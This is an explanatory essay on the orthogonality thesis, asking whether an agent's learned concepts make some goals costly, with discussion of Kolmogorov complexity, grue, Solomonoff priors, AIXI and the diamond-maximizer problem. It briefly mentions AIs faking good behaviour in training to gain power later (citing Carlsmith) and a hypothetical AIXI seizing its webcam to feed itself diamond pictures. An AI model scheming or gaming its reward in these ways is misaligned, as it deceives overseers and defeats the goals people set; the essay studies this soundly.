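# Does what an AI has learned about the world limit the goals it can efficiently pursue?

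## What it means for a goal to be cheap or costly

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it ultimately wants. The standard example is a machine that is far better than any human at science and strategy and uses all of that ability to make paperclips. People who work on the safety of advanced AI care about the thesis because two of their basic assumptions rest on it. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, lists them: it is possible to build a benevolent AI, and it is possible to try, fail, and be left with an AI that does not become benevolent on its own.

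Some objections to the thesis come from moral philosophy and hold that if there are moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent will find them and act on them. Another objection, which needs no moral premise, is that an agent has to frame its goal in concepts it has learned, and those concepts make some goals easy to hold, some awkward and some unavailable. Defenders of the thesis reply that a very capable agent incurs any extra cost only once, and that the cost then stops mattering. Who is right depends a good deal on what "cost" means, and people in this debate use the word in several ways.

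### Bostrom's thesis and Armstrong's restriction

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and doesn't include wisdom or decency.

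The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions, and several of them concern the memory or processing power a goal requires. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motivations. An agent may also have to connect a goal to its decision processes before it counts as having the goal, and that takes processing power. Bostrom also describes a capable agent with a reason to delete part of its own goal. If one clause of its utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) takes a lot of memory to store and is very unlikely ever to change a decision, the agent does better by that same function if it deletes the clause.

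Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and grants that the thesis "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. An agent that wants to be much less efficient, for example, will not stay intelligent for long. Other goals are too complex to use, and Armstrong's examples are one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe and one that takes the agent twenty years to check each time. After excluding both groups, he claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal "of feasible complexity".

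Armstrong does not say where feasible complexity ends, and the two examples are so far beyond any plausible limit that nobody would argue about them. The current dispute is about the many goals whose complexity falls between paperclips and five planets. In a footnote, Armstrong also sets aside the question of how an agent measures whether it has achieved its goal, including the symbol grounding problem (how a symbol inside a system comes to stand for something outside it). That question covers much of what the later critics care about.

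### Weak and strong orthogonality

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky split the orthogonality thesis into a weak and a strong claim in an Arbital entry. The weak claim is that arbitrarily intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist. The strong claim is that such an agent involves no extra difficulty "above and beyond the computational tractability of that goal", meaning the difficulty of working out how to achieve it.

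Yudkowsky explains the clause with a thought experiment in which aliens offer humanity a fortune for every paperclip it makes. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so the questions "how many paperclips would this policy produce?" and "which policy produces the most?" are tractable. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has to answer the same two questions and, if strong orthogonality is true, can do so at least as well as the people working for pay. It doesn't need to be kept from noticing that paperclips are pointless. By contrast, nobody could make a cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero more often, however much they were paid, because the output of such a hash is practically impossible to steer. An agent with this goal would also get nowhere, but strong orthogonality allows for that because the difficulty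 comes from the goal itself.

In Yudkowsky's usage, a goal's tractability covers the search for outward actions that achieve outward results. If an agent had special trouble continuing to want paperclips, or building successors that want them, that would count against the thesis, because he means the thesis to be true in practice and not by definition.

The entry gives no such rule for the effort of learning the concept of a paperclip. The thought experiment suggests that this effort counts as part of the goal's tractability. Someone whom the aliens hired to make an object nobody on Earth had heard of would first have to learn what the object was, and so would an agent that wanted the object for its own sake. If the effort counts, strong orthogonality survives, but it is less informative because it is compatible with enormous differences in how hard goals are to hold. Otherwise, strong orthogonality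 is false for any agent with gaps in its knowledge, which is every agent. A fair amount of the argument between critics and defenders comes from reading the tractability clause in these two ways.

### Native, derived and absent variables

A world model is the part of an agent, explicit or implicit, that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the agent's own actions. In some designs it is a separate component. Beren Millidge, in *Orthogonality is expensive*, describes an agent with three parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks those consequences, and a planner that picks the plan whose predicted consequences rank highest. An engineer could replace the reward function in such an agent without changing the other parts. Many trained systems aren't divided this way. They learn directly which action to take, and whatever they know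 about the world is spread through the same parameters that encode their behavior.

Either way, the model describes the world in some set of variables and concepts. This set is the agent's learned ontology. (Philosophers use "ontology" for the study of what exists; here it means something closer to the column headings of a database.)

Suppose a household robot records the temperature of a room once a minute. Temperature is a native variable, meaning that the robot's world model represents it directly. The day's average temperature is a derived variable, because the model does not represent it but the robot can compute it from what the model does represent. The concentration of radon, a radioactive gas, is an absent variable, because the robot has no sensor for it and cannot work it out from anything it stores.

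Let $\phi(w)$ be everything the robot's model retains when the world is in condition $w$. A variable $V$ is derived if some function $f$ gives $V(w) = f(\phi(w))$ for every $w$. It is absent if there are two conditions $w$ and $w'$ that leave the model in the same state, $\phi(w) = \phi(w')$, while $V(w) \neq V(w')$. For example, two houses can have identical temperature records and very different radon levels. Any function of the temperature record returns the same answer for both, so it is wrong about at least one of them, however fast the robot's processor is. The robot might notice that people shut their windows in cold weather and guess that radon builds up then, but this is only an estimate and can be wrong in exactly the houses where accuracy matters. To do better, the robot needs new data, from a radon meter or perhaps from a survey of the district.

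The classification depends on what the model keeps, which may be less than what the sensors delivered. If the robot overwrites each reading with the next and stores no running total, yesterday's average becomes absent too, even though the robot once had every reading needed to compute it. Millidge makes the same point about agents that learn only from reward. Their training retains the information needed for the reward, and the rest "is ignored and cannot be recovered".

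### Four kinds of cost

The simplest way for a goal to be costly is to take a lot of memory to write down in the agent's own vocabulary. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" is very short for the robot, while a goal about the day's average temperature needs a few more lines to define the average. Armstrong's five planets example is the most extreme case.

The data needed to pursue a goal are separate from the memory needed to store it. Someone can write "keep radon low" into the robot's memory in a few bytes, but the robot still cannot tell whether it is succeeding, because it lacks a stream of radon measurements and enough experience to learn how its actions affect them.

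A derived variable can also require computation each time the agent uses it, as in Armstrong's twenty-year goal. A robot that takes one reading a minute and computes the day's average from scratch at midnight has to add up 1,440 numbers. If it keeps a running total and a count instead, each new reading takes two additions, and the robot can get the average at any moment with one division. The computation needed to use a derived variable therefore depends on how the agent has organised its memory. An agent that uses one often has good reason to store it, which turns it into a native variable.

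The remaining cost is losing ground to rivals, so it depends on whether the AI has any. A robot alone in a house can spend a tenth of its effort translating its goal without being at a disadvantage. If it competes for resources with machines that don't have to translate their goals, that lost effort may determine which of them survives.

Description and data are normally one-off costs: the agent spends a fixed amount once and can then use the goal. Computation at each use is a running cost. The distinction matters because the two behave differently as agents grow. Let an agent have a lifetime budget of $B$ units of computation, let $F$ be the one-off cost of its goal, and let it evaluate the goal $n$ times at an extra cost of $c$ each time. The share of its budget that goes on having this goal instead of a simpler one is

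$$\frac{F + nc}{B}.$$

As $B$ grows, $F/B$ shrinks towards zero, as the defenders argue. But $nc/B$ shrinks only if the agent's budget grows faster than the number of times it consults its goal, and an agent that plans more as it gets more computation also consults its goal more. If it consults its goal once in every 1,000 units of computation, and each consultation takes 10 extra units, the goal takes up 1 per cent of its computation regardless of the size of its budget.

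### Can it exist, can it compete, will training produce it?

Three questions about agents with unusual goals often run together, and an answer to one of them settles little about the others.

Weak orthogonality is the claim that such an agent can exist. Armstrong argues for it mainly by imagining a designer with unlimited computing power and some goal G, who tries to build an agent that could run in the real world and would pursue G as well as possible. Anyone who denies the thesis must hold that even this designer would fail, which Armstrong finds extraordinarily hard to believe. One critic, William Gillis, does dispute that such an agent can exist for every goal. In *The Orthogonality Thesis Ontological Crises*, he argues that some utility functions do not map coherently onto the physics of our universe, and that a mind built around one of them would not function.

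Armstrong's designer delivers the best real-world agent for G, but it doesn't follow that this agent would be as good at achieving its goal as the best agent with a different goal and equal resources. The strong orthogonality thesis makes that further claim, while allowing that some goals are inherently harder than others.

A goal can be possible, and no handicap to an agent that has it, yet almost never result from training. Bostrom states in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis does not imply it would be practically easy to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal. Armstrong adds that developers will aim at a narrow region of the space of goals, using particular methods, and may miss.

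Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design from orthogonality at runtime. Orthogonality in design means that engineers could build an agent for any goal. Orthogonality at runtime means that one finished agent could switch among arbitrary goals while operating. Millidge calls the second kind expensive because such an agent must carry information that is irrelevant to its present goal in case a later goal needs it. Commenters objected, correctly, that the orthogonality thesis had only ever been about design. But most of the evidence on costs comes from agents that already exist, and for those the practical question is what changing their goals would take.

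### The two arguments

The critics' case, assembled from several writers, runs as follows.

1. An agent that represents its own goal must do so in the language of its world model. This is the starting point of *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, an essay from 2026, which limits the premise to goals that the agent itself represents, as opposed to goals that an observer reads into its behaviour.
2. An agent is smaller than its world and has to compress it, so its model leaves things out. The same essay argues this for all agents that are part of their environment, and Millidge for agents trained on a single reward.
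3. For any given agent, then, some goals are cheap, some are costly, and some are out of reach until it learns more.
4. Part of the cost recurs. The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026), in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, argues that a paperclip maximizer has to keep translating between physics, as it currently understands physics, and a loose human notion of bent wire. It must also keep that notion intact through every ontology shift, that is, every change in the basic concepts of its world model.
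5. Where agents compete, those with a recurring cost lose to those without it. This too is lumpenspace's premise, and the expected winners are agents whose goals run directly through becoming more intelligent and keeping their options open.

*Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* claims that the dependence of goals on a model's language is enough to kill the orthogonality thesis "stone-dead". This goes too far, because Bostrom made an exception for systems too simple to hold complex goals, and a concept too large for any agent smaller than the world is the same kind of case as Armstrong's five-planet goal. The argument does show that some feasible goals are more costly than others, which neither Bostrom nor Armstrong examined. By contrast, lumpenspace's essay concedes weak orthogonality outright and disputes the belief that arbitrary goals would remain a plausible outcome of realistic training,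 self-modification and competition.

Defenders can draw on these premises in reply.

1. The thesis concerns what the whole space of possible designs contains, so an architecture that cannot hold some goal is no counterexample. Yudkowsky supplies one such architecture himself: AIXI-tl, a computable approximation to an idealised optimal agent, can care only about direct functions of its sensory data.
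2. The difficulty of a concept is part of the tractability of any goal that uses it. A commenter makes this reply under *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*.
3. Competent agents already pursue long chains of subgoals without letting one spoil another, and one more target at the end of the chain adds little. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* compares an agent that gathers resources to make paperclips with an agent that gathers them to hoard. For both, nearly all the thinking goes into matters like how to build a space probe.
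4. If some extra cost remains, the agent will pay it. The same entry imagines a goal that adds 5 per cent to the computation and concludes that an agent with this goal should simply spend the 5 per cent.
5. A highly intelligent agent can acquire whatever concept its goal requires, and it pays for the concept once. The reply needs this premise whenever a goal involves an absent variable. *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* anticipates the claim that enough intelligence makes any goal representable, and rejects it for agents smaller than their environment.

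The comparison between making paperclips and hoarding resources is persuasive, but it assumes an agent that can already recognise a paperclip when it reaches the end of the chain. It therefore applies to native variables and to derived ones that take little computation, but not to absent ones. The argument about the 5 per cent is also limited, because Arbital's case is an agent choosing what helpers to build. Such an agent would be foolish to save computation by building helpers that want something else, but an independent rival has no reason to accept the same handicap. There is also disagreement about how large a handicap is compatible with strong orthogonality. In the comments on Arbital, Yudkowsky proposed that 95 per cent of the cognitive efficiency of other agents would be sufficient, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano had assumed that the gap must vanish as agents become more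 sophisticated.

### Unequal costs without convergence

The best-known position between the two camps is the Obliqueness Thesis, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor put forward in 2024. The thesis is that as agents become more intelligent, their values tend to change but do not all converge. In lumpenspace's view, this is correct but too cautious, because the values move towards intelligence as an end in itself.

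Goals can be unequal in cost without convergence, which is a further claim. We could add a second robot to the house, with a radon meter but no thermometer. Keeping radon low would be cheap for the new robot and unavailable to the old one, and the reverse would be true for temperature. Each robot's ontology makes goals very unequal in cost, but neither goal is costly for both. The critics' first three premises are true of both robots, yet someone who wants a radon-minimizing machine can just choose the new one.

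Strong orthogonality requires that for each goal there be some capable agent that holds it without undue difficulty. Showing that a goal fits one agent's concepts badly doesn't refute this, because an agent with other concepts might hold the goal easily. A critic who objects on grounds of cost needs goals that are costly for every sufficiently capable agent. This requires the ontologies of capable agents to resemble one another, at least in what they leave out or can reach only by a long computation. If they do, the same goals will be cheap for all of these agents; otherwise, a goal's cost will depend on what each agent happens to have learned.

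## One goal written in two vocabularies

The defenders reply that an unfamiliar concept adds overhead for an agent only once. This claim has an exact counterpart in a theorem about the lengths of computer programs. The theorem is easy to prove, but it covers less than people who talk of "constant overhead" usually want it to.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that makes a particular computer print the string. For a computer $U$ and a string $x$,

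$$K_U(x) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = x\,\}.$$

A very long string can have a low complexity. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of sending someone the first ten billion digits of π. At four bits per digit, the message takes 40 billion bits, but the sender could instead transmit a one-line formula for π and let the receiver's computer work out the digits. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no such shortcut, so the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the record itself.

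If we treat a goal as a function that scores descriptions of outcomes, it too has a Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that computes those scores.

The answer depends on the computer, or equivalently on the programming language, and the invariance theorem limits by how much. Let $U$ and $V$ be universal computers, meaning that each can imitate any other computer if it first reads a suitable program. Then there is a constant $c$ such that

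$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where $c$ is the length of an interpreter for $V$ written in the language of $U$. (An interpreter is a program that lets one computer run programs meant for another.) To prove this, take the shortest program for $x$ on $V$, which has $K_V(x)$ bits. Put the interpreter in front of it and feed the whole thing to $U$. The interpreter runs the rest just as $V$ would have, and $x$ comes out. This program has $K_V(x) + c$ bits, so the shortest program for $x$ on $U$ cannot be longer than that. The interpreter is the same whatever $x$ is, which is why $c$ is a constant. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves the inequality for whole functions as well as for strings, and a goal that scores outcomes is a function.

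To apply the theorem to the dispute about goals, let $U$ be the vocabulary an agent already has and $V$ a vocabulary in which some goal has a short description. The interpreter is then a dictionary from one to the other. The same dictionary works for every goal with a short description in $V$, so an agent that acquired it to make paperclips could also use it to make staples.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented two colour words that show how much vocabulary matters. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, say 1 January 2036, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. "Bleen" is the same with the colours swapped. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue.

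"All emeralds are green" is a simpler hypothesis than "all emeralds are grue" only for people who start out with the word "green". English speakers need a date and an "or" to define grue, but someone who grew up with grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if first observed before 2036, and bleen otherwise", which contains the same date and the same choice. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) lists this among the problems for Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis.

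The same goes for goals. "Collect green stones" is shorter than "collect grue stones" in English but longer in the other language. This is compatible with the invariance theorem, because the dictionary takes only a line or two in either direction, so the lengths hardly change, even though the order of the two goals does. If the length of a goal never differs by more than $c$ bits between two languages, the same goal is certain to be simpler in both only when the gap between the two goals is more than $2c$ bits in one of the languages.

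Description length doesn't capture one difference between "green" and "grue." The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out that people can tell whether a thing is green without knowing the date, but not whether it is grue. A machine that collects grue stones has to know when someone first observed each stone, so it needs records that a collector of green stones doesn't need.

### What 10,000 bits can do

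The numbers in this example are invented. A goal takes 200 bits in the vocabulary that suits it best, and an agent without that vocabulary needs an interpreter of 10,000 bits. The agent is a neural network with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 16 bits. The goal and its interpreter together take up 10,200 of the agent's 16 trillion bits, less than a billionth of its storage. Real networks don't pack information that tightly, but even if each parameter held only one useful bit, the share would be about one part in a hundred million.

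Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023), on whether AIs might fake good behaviour in training in order to gain power later, gives a similar estimate for concepts a model already has. Aiming the model at one of them instead of another takes at most about 50 extra parameters, or "one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model's capacity".

The same 10,000 bits matter a great deal if some process picks the agent's program at random. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed giving each program a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is its length in bits. Bédard describes this weight as the chance that a monkey typing random bits produces exactly that program. Each additional bit halves the chance. A goal that needs the interpreter is therefore less likely than a 200-bit goal in the agent's own vocabulary by a factor of $2^{10{,}000}$, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Even 20 extra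 bits, fewer than it takes to store three letters of ordinary text, make a goal about a million times less likely.

So a constant can make no difference to what an agent is able to do and still determine which goal it has. The defenders' reply is about ability, and therefore gives no reason to expect paperclip maximizers to be common among agents that nobody designed to want paperclips.

Solomonoff meant these weights for prediction, where a low starting weight does only limited damage. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the proof. A predictor's loss on each observation is the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to what happened, so a bigger surprise adds a bigger loss. If a predictor mixes many hypotheses, its total loss exceeds that of any one of them by at most $-\log w$, where $w$ is that hypothesis's starting weight. For a hypothesis 10,200 bits long,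 the extra loss is at most 10,200 bits, however long the predictor runs, so the average extra loss per observation shrinks toward zero as data accumulate.

Ordinary experience doesn't correct goals in this way, because no fact about stones is evidence against wanting grue ones. Training can favour one goal over another by rewarding the behaviour it leads to, but only if the two goals lead to different behaviour. If training ends before 2036, a machine that wants green stones and a machine that wants grue stones receive the same reward, so training doesn't change the odds between them. Suppose it takes 20 bits to define the colour that a language has no word for. Solomonoff's weights then favour green by about a million to one if the programs are written in English, and favour grue by the same odds if they are written in the other language.

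In some cases, a constant does affect ability. Hutter's AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every program that could be generating its observations, weights each one in Solomonoff's way, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI can misbehave drastically if program length is measured on an unlucky choice of computer. In one of their constructions, AIXI starts with a strong belief that it will get no more reward if it departs from some fixed routine. It therefore never departs from the routine and never sees the evidence that would prove the belief wrong. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, although in pure prediction a change of computer alters the number of errors only by a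 constant. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that more exploration alleviates the problem, for example if the agent sometimes acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis. These results concern the language of the agent's beliefs, so they don't show that an awkward goal makes an agent less capable. But for any agent that chooses what it will observe, it is unsafe to assume that a difference can't matter because it is only a constant.

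### Why training is not a random draw of programs

Engineers train a network by adjusting a fixed number of parameters in many small steps, not by drawing programs at random. Each step reduces the network's error on some data. A parameter that helps to store an interpreter takes up no more room than one that does nothing. The resulting goal depends on the data, the order in which they arrive and the path the adjustments take, as well as on length.

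Training could not match Solomonoff's method exactly. Sterkenburg sets out an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that no computable predictor learns every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, there is a sequence of zeros and ones in which every digit is one the predictor gave a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the pattern is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's method is exempt only because no computer can carry it out in full.

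There is still some resemblance. Engineers commonly use weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's parameters small. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each parameter with fixed precision. Musat proves that the smallest norm (a measure of overall parameter size) with which such a network can compute a function $f$ grows in proportion to $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$. The best possible network under a well-chosen penalty therefore compresses about as well as the single most probable program under Solomonoff's weights.

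This is weaker support for the million-to-one odds than it may seem. Training may not reach the best possible network, and Musat doubts that the full distribution of networks under common assumptions matches Solomonoff's weights. The proof also shows only that a ratio approaches one as functions become more complex. Two quantities in the trillions can have a ratio very close to one and still differ by far more than 10,000, so the theorem doesn't establish whether weight decay would remove one interpreter from a large model. Simplicity probably has some influence on which goals training produces, but the factor of two per bit comes from Solomonoff's weights and has not been established for neural networks.

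### Goals that reuse the agent's machinery

Taylor, in arguing for the Obliqueness Thesis, turns strong orthogonality into a statement about code length. If $A$ is the machinery that makes an agent intelligent and $G$ is its goal, the thesis would imply that

$$K(A, G) \approx K(A) + K(G),$$

give or take a constant. Taylor thinks this is false, because a goal that reuses parts of the agent's machinery has a shorter description. The example is a mind that works by building algebraic structures and looking for analogies between them and the world. A goal about such structures would take few extra bits in that mind, so some pairings of intelligence and goal are more natural than others.

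A standard result, the chain rule, shows how large this effect can be. In Bédard's notation it reads

$$K(A, G) = K(A) + K(G \mid A^*) + O(1).$$

Here $A^*$ is the shortest program for $A$, and $K(G \mid A^*)$ is the length of the shortest program for $G$ on a computer that already has $A^*$. $O(1)$ is an error that stays below some fixed constant. Reuse saves $K(G) - K(G \mid A^*)$ bits. No program has a negative length, so apart from the constant, the saving cannot exceed $K(G)$, the length of the shortest program for $G$.

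In the example with invented numbers, the goal takes up to 10,200 bits in a language that lacks the interpreter. An agent with nothing relevant in its machinery needs all of those bits, while an agent whose world model contains the interpreter needs only 200. Reuse avoids the same 10,000 bits that translation adds. As before, those bits matter very little for a network with a trillion parameters but enormously under Solomonoff's weights.

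Taylor does connect code length with how likely an agent is, and the argument is strong on that subject. It is much weaker against the claim that a capable agent can have any goal without extra difficulty. The total length is at most $K(A) + K(G)$, and reuse can only reduce it, so some goals add less than their own length and none adds more.

Defenders should not rely too heavily on that ceiling, because $K(A, G)$ is the length of a program that prints the machinery and the goal, which doesn't produce an agent that pursues the goal. If a perfect definition of a paperclip is added to the code of a chess program, the program still only plays chess. In Millidge's three-part design, where the reward function is a separate component, connecting the goal to the machinery takes a few instructions. In a network whose goals and skills share the same parameters, researchers can't use description length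 to estimate how hard the connection is to make. They have to measure it by training the network towards a new objective.

### Can the constant be removed?

The invariance theorem puts no limit on the size of $c$. Müller illustrates this with two computers and a string $s$ of a million coin tosses. $U_{\text{nice}}$ is an ordinary computer. $U_{\text{bad}}$ prints $s$ if its program is the single digit 0, and if the program begins with a 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as $U_{\text{nice}}$ would. Both are universal. On $U_{\text{nice}}$, $s$ has a complexity of about a million bits, and a random program prints it with probability about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. On $U_{\text{bad}}$, its complexity is one bit and the probability is above one half. $U_{\text{bad}}$ needs one extra bit to imitate $U_{\text{nice}}$, but $U_{\text{nice}}$ needs about a million to imitate $U_{\text{bad}}$, because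 the interpreter has to contain $s$.

Almost anyone would call $U_{\text{bad}}$ rigged, and Müller tried to make that judgement precise using a random walk among universal computers. At each step, the current computer reads a random digit, and the walk moves to the computer that behaves as the current one does after reading that digit, provided it is still universal. The walk reaches $U_{\text{nice}}$ from $U_{\text{bad}}$ in one step, but returning takes a very improbable series of about a million digits. If the walk settled down in the long run, the share of time it spent at each computer would measure how natural that computer is. Averaging complexity over all computers, weighted by these shares, would then give a measure that didn't depend on any arbitrary choice.

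The walk does not settle into stable shares. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal computers, each more likely than the last to lead to its successor, and a walk that starts on the chain has at least a 28 per cent chance of never returning. Certain smaller classes of computers do have stable shares, but relabelling the outputs of every computer in such a class produces other classes that are equally justified. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the constant must fail, because the things that strings describe can always be renamed. The argument for this broader conclusion is good, but it is not a proof. Swapping the labels "green" and "blue" for everything first observed from 2036 onwards is one such renaming, and nothing in the mathematics of programs favours either set of labels.

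Hutter called the search for natural computers the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. One suggestion was to admit only computers that have a short interpreter on some reference computer, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* observes, the choice of reference computer is still arbitrary. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the universe itself as the reference and measuring a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. Most of the field works without a solution. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the usual practice is to prove only theorems that hold for every choice of universal computer.

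Solomonoff wanted to keep the choice of computer. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, he found an objective computer but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. His view suits the question of what goals an agent can hold, because an agent that has learned about the world already has a language, its learned ontology. The useful measure of a goal's length is how much must be added to what the agent already has. There is no similar measure for minds in general, so description length alone cannot show that paperclips are a complicated goal for every possible intelligence.

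### Time, data and discarded information

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure how long a program runs. Bédard's one-line formula for π is $4(1 - \tfrac13 + \tfrac15 - \dots)$. After $N$ terms the error is roughly $1/N$, so ten correct digits take about ten billion terms, and ten billion correct digits would take a number of terms that itself has ten billion digits. Slightly longer formulas compute the same digits in reasonable time. Likewise, the shortest description of a goal may be far too slow to use. An interpreter adds its 10,000 bits to the description only once, but it runs every time the agent evaluates the goal. If it makes each evaluation fifty times slower, the invariance theorem does not limit that slowdown. The theorem's constant is also fixed only for a given pair of languages. After an ontology shift the agent has a new language, and the old interpreter may no longer work.

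The theorem also assumes that someone can write the interpreter. An agent may instead have to learn it from examples, such as objects that a person has labeled as paperclips or not paperclips. Each label supplies at most one bit of information, so picking out one interpreter among $2^{10{,}000}$ equally plausible ones takes at least 10,000 examples, and normally many more, because most labels are partly predictable from earlier ones. The agent still has to learn the interpreter only once, but it needs this data to do so.

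An interpreter cannot help if the goal depends on a variable missing from the world model, as radon was for the robot with only a thermometer. Suppose an agent's world model keeps only the number of coins on a table, and its designer wants it to care how many lie heads up. With 100 coins there are $2^{100}$ arrangements, and the model is in the same state for all of them. By the data processing inequality, computation on a record cannot increase the information the record carries about something else. The invariance theorem still holds, but it limits only the length of the definition of "heads", which needs the faces of the coins as input.

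If the agent tries to maximize heads anyway, it keeps adding coins to the table rather than turning any over. It assumes the coins are fair, so it expects 50 heads. Turning a coin from tails to heads doesn't change its model, while adding ten coins raises the expected number of heads by five. To pursue the goal its designer had in mind, the agent needs a camera and seven bits of memory, enough to store any number from 0 to 100. That is very little memory, but the agent has to look again whenever somebody may have touched the coins.

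## A diamond maximizer that discovers nuclear physics

An interpreter between two vocabularies is useful only while both stay the same, and an agent that does science keeps revising its own. The best-known thought experiment about this involves a machine whose goal is to make diamond and which then learns that atoms have parts. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* poses the problem of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond seems a good choice because it has an exact definition. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded (sharing electrons) to exactly four other carbon atoms. The program may use unlimited computing power, so it can't fail because the goal takes too long to compute.

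### A world of numbered atoms

The obvious candidate for a diamond maximizer is Hutter's AIXI. Suppose it sees through a webcam. Each program it considers predicts the bits the webcam will send, and those predictions are the only part of the program that people know how to read. One program might contain a model of the world that is correct for every atom, but there is no general rule for finding the carbon in it. Another might predict well by simulating a civilisation that does the predicting. AIXI's designers could reward it for seeing pictures of diamonds, but its best plan would then be to take control of the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

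*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from rewards to a general class of utility functions. This doesn't solve the problem, because these functions score histories of actions and observations, and a diamond the agent never observes leaves no trace in the history.

Arbital's next candidate, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of classical atoms, as physicists pictured them around 1900. Every hypothesis represents each atom as a token with a number for its element (6 for carbon), followed by a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Because carbon is built into every world model the agent could have, the goal can be a very short program that counts the tokens of type 6 whose list contains exactly four others of type 6.

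The physics of 1900 got some everyday phenomena badly wrong, so the programmers have to add special rules for everything they have observed so far. They also have to give the agent a simple way to compute its webcam's signal from a simulated universe, for example from the simulated light that reaches the lens. The agent then works like AIXI, except that it chooses the action with the highest expected amount of diamond instead of the highest expected reward.

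### The computer outside the world

Suppose the agent sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A human physicist would give up classical atoms, but AIXI-atomic can't, because all its hypotheses include them. It has to find a universe of classical atoms in which a webcam would show these results. It could add a special rule for each surprising experiment, but then the hypothesis would keep getting longer. It could instead suppose that the universe contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. Like the interpreter in the invariance theorem, the computer takes a fixed number of bits to describe, however many experiments follow. After enough experiments, this is the simplest hypothesis that still fits the data, and the agent comes to believe it.

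The agent still predicts almost as well as before, since the simulated physics gives the same forecasts as real physics. But it now regards the carbon around it as data in a computer's memory, and its goal counts only diamonds in the universe outside the simulation, where that computer is. The agent therefore chooses its actions for their effects on that outside universe. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would do, but there is no reason to expect it to fill our universe with diamond.

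Arbital describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about "fundamental" carbon, meaning carbon that has no smaller parts. A short calculation shows that this description is exact. Take a second agent that does believe in quantum physics but gives every quantum universe the same score $k$, whatever happens in it. It keeps a small probability $\varepsilon$ for universes of classical atoms, where it scores the amount of diamond $D$ and otherwise agrees with AIXI-atomic. Its expected score for an action $a$ is

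$$(1-\varepsilon)\,k + \varepsilon\, E[D \mid a, \text{classical atoms}].$$

No action changes which physics is true, so the first term is the same for every action, and the agent ranks actions by the second term alone. The ranking is the same whether $\varepsilon$ is one in ten or one in $10^{30}$. AIXI-atomic also ranks the actions in this order, so nobody could tell from an agent's behaviour whether it was unable to believe in quantum physics or was indifferent to everything in a quantum world.

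AIXI-atomic never undergoes an ontology shift, although writers on orthogonality often cite this story as an example of what such a shift does to a goal. It keeps its vocabulary, its goal and nearly all its predictive skill, yet it stops working on the diamonds its designers had in mind. It fails because it has no means of translation, so the story doesn't show how many resources translation would take.

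### Which atoms count as carbon?

After discovering the nucleus, an agent with common sense would instead conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons in the nucleus, that a bond was a pair of shared electrons, and that it should keep making diamonds. Arbital calls finding a general rule for reinterpreting goals in this way the utility rebinding problem, and reports that nobody has a candidate formula.

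Even the common-sense version leaves some questions open. Most carbon nuclei have six protons and six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight neutrons. It forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon and weighs more. An agent that had only heard of "type 6" has to decide whether carbon-14 is included, even though it may already know all the physics of carbon-14. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* avoids the question by defining a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, which is a good definition but was written with knowledge of neutrons.

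The choice of definition makes little difference in this case. About 1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons. If an atom counted only when it and its four neighbours all had six neutrons, an ordinary diamond would score about 5 per cent lower. Carbon-12 is the stable isotope that uses the least matter per atom, so a maximizer would probably make mostly carbon-12 under either definition.

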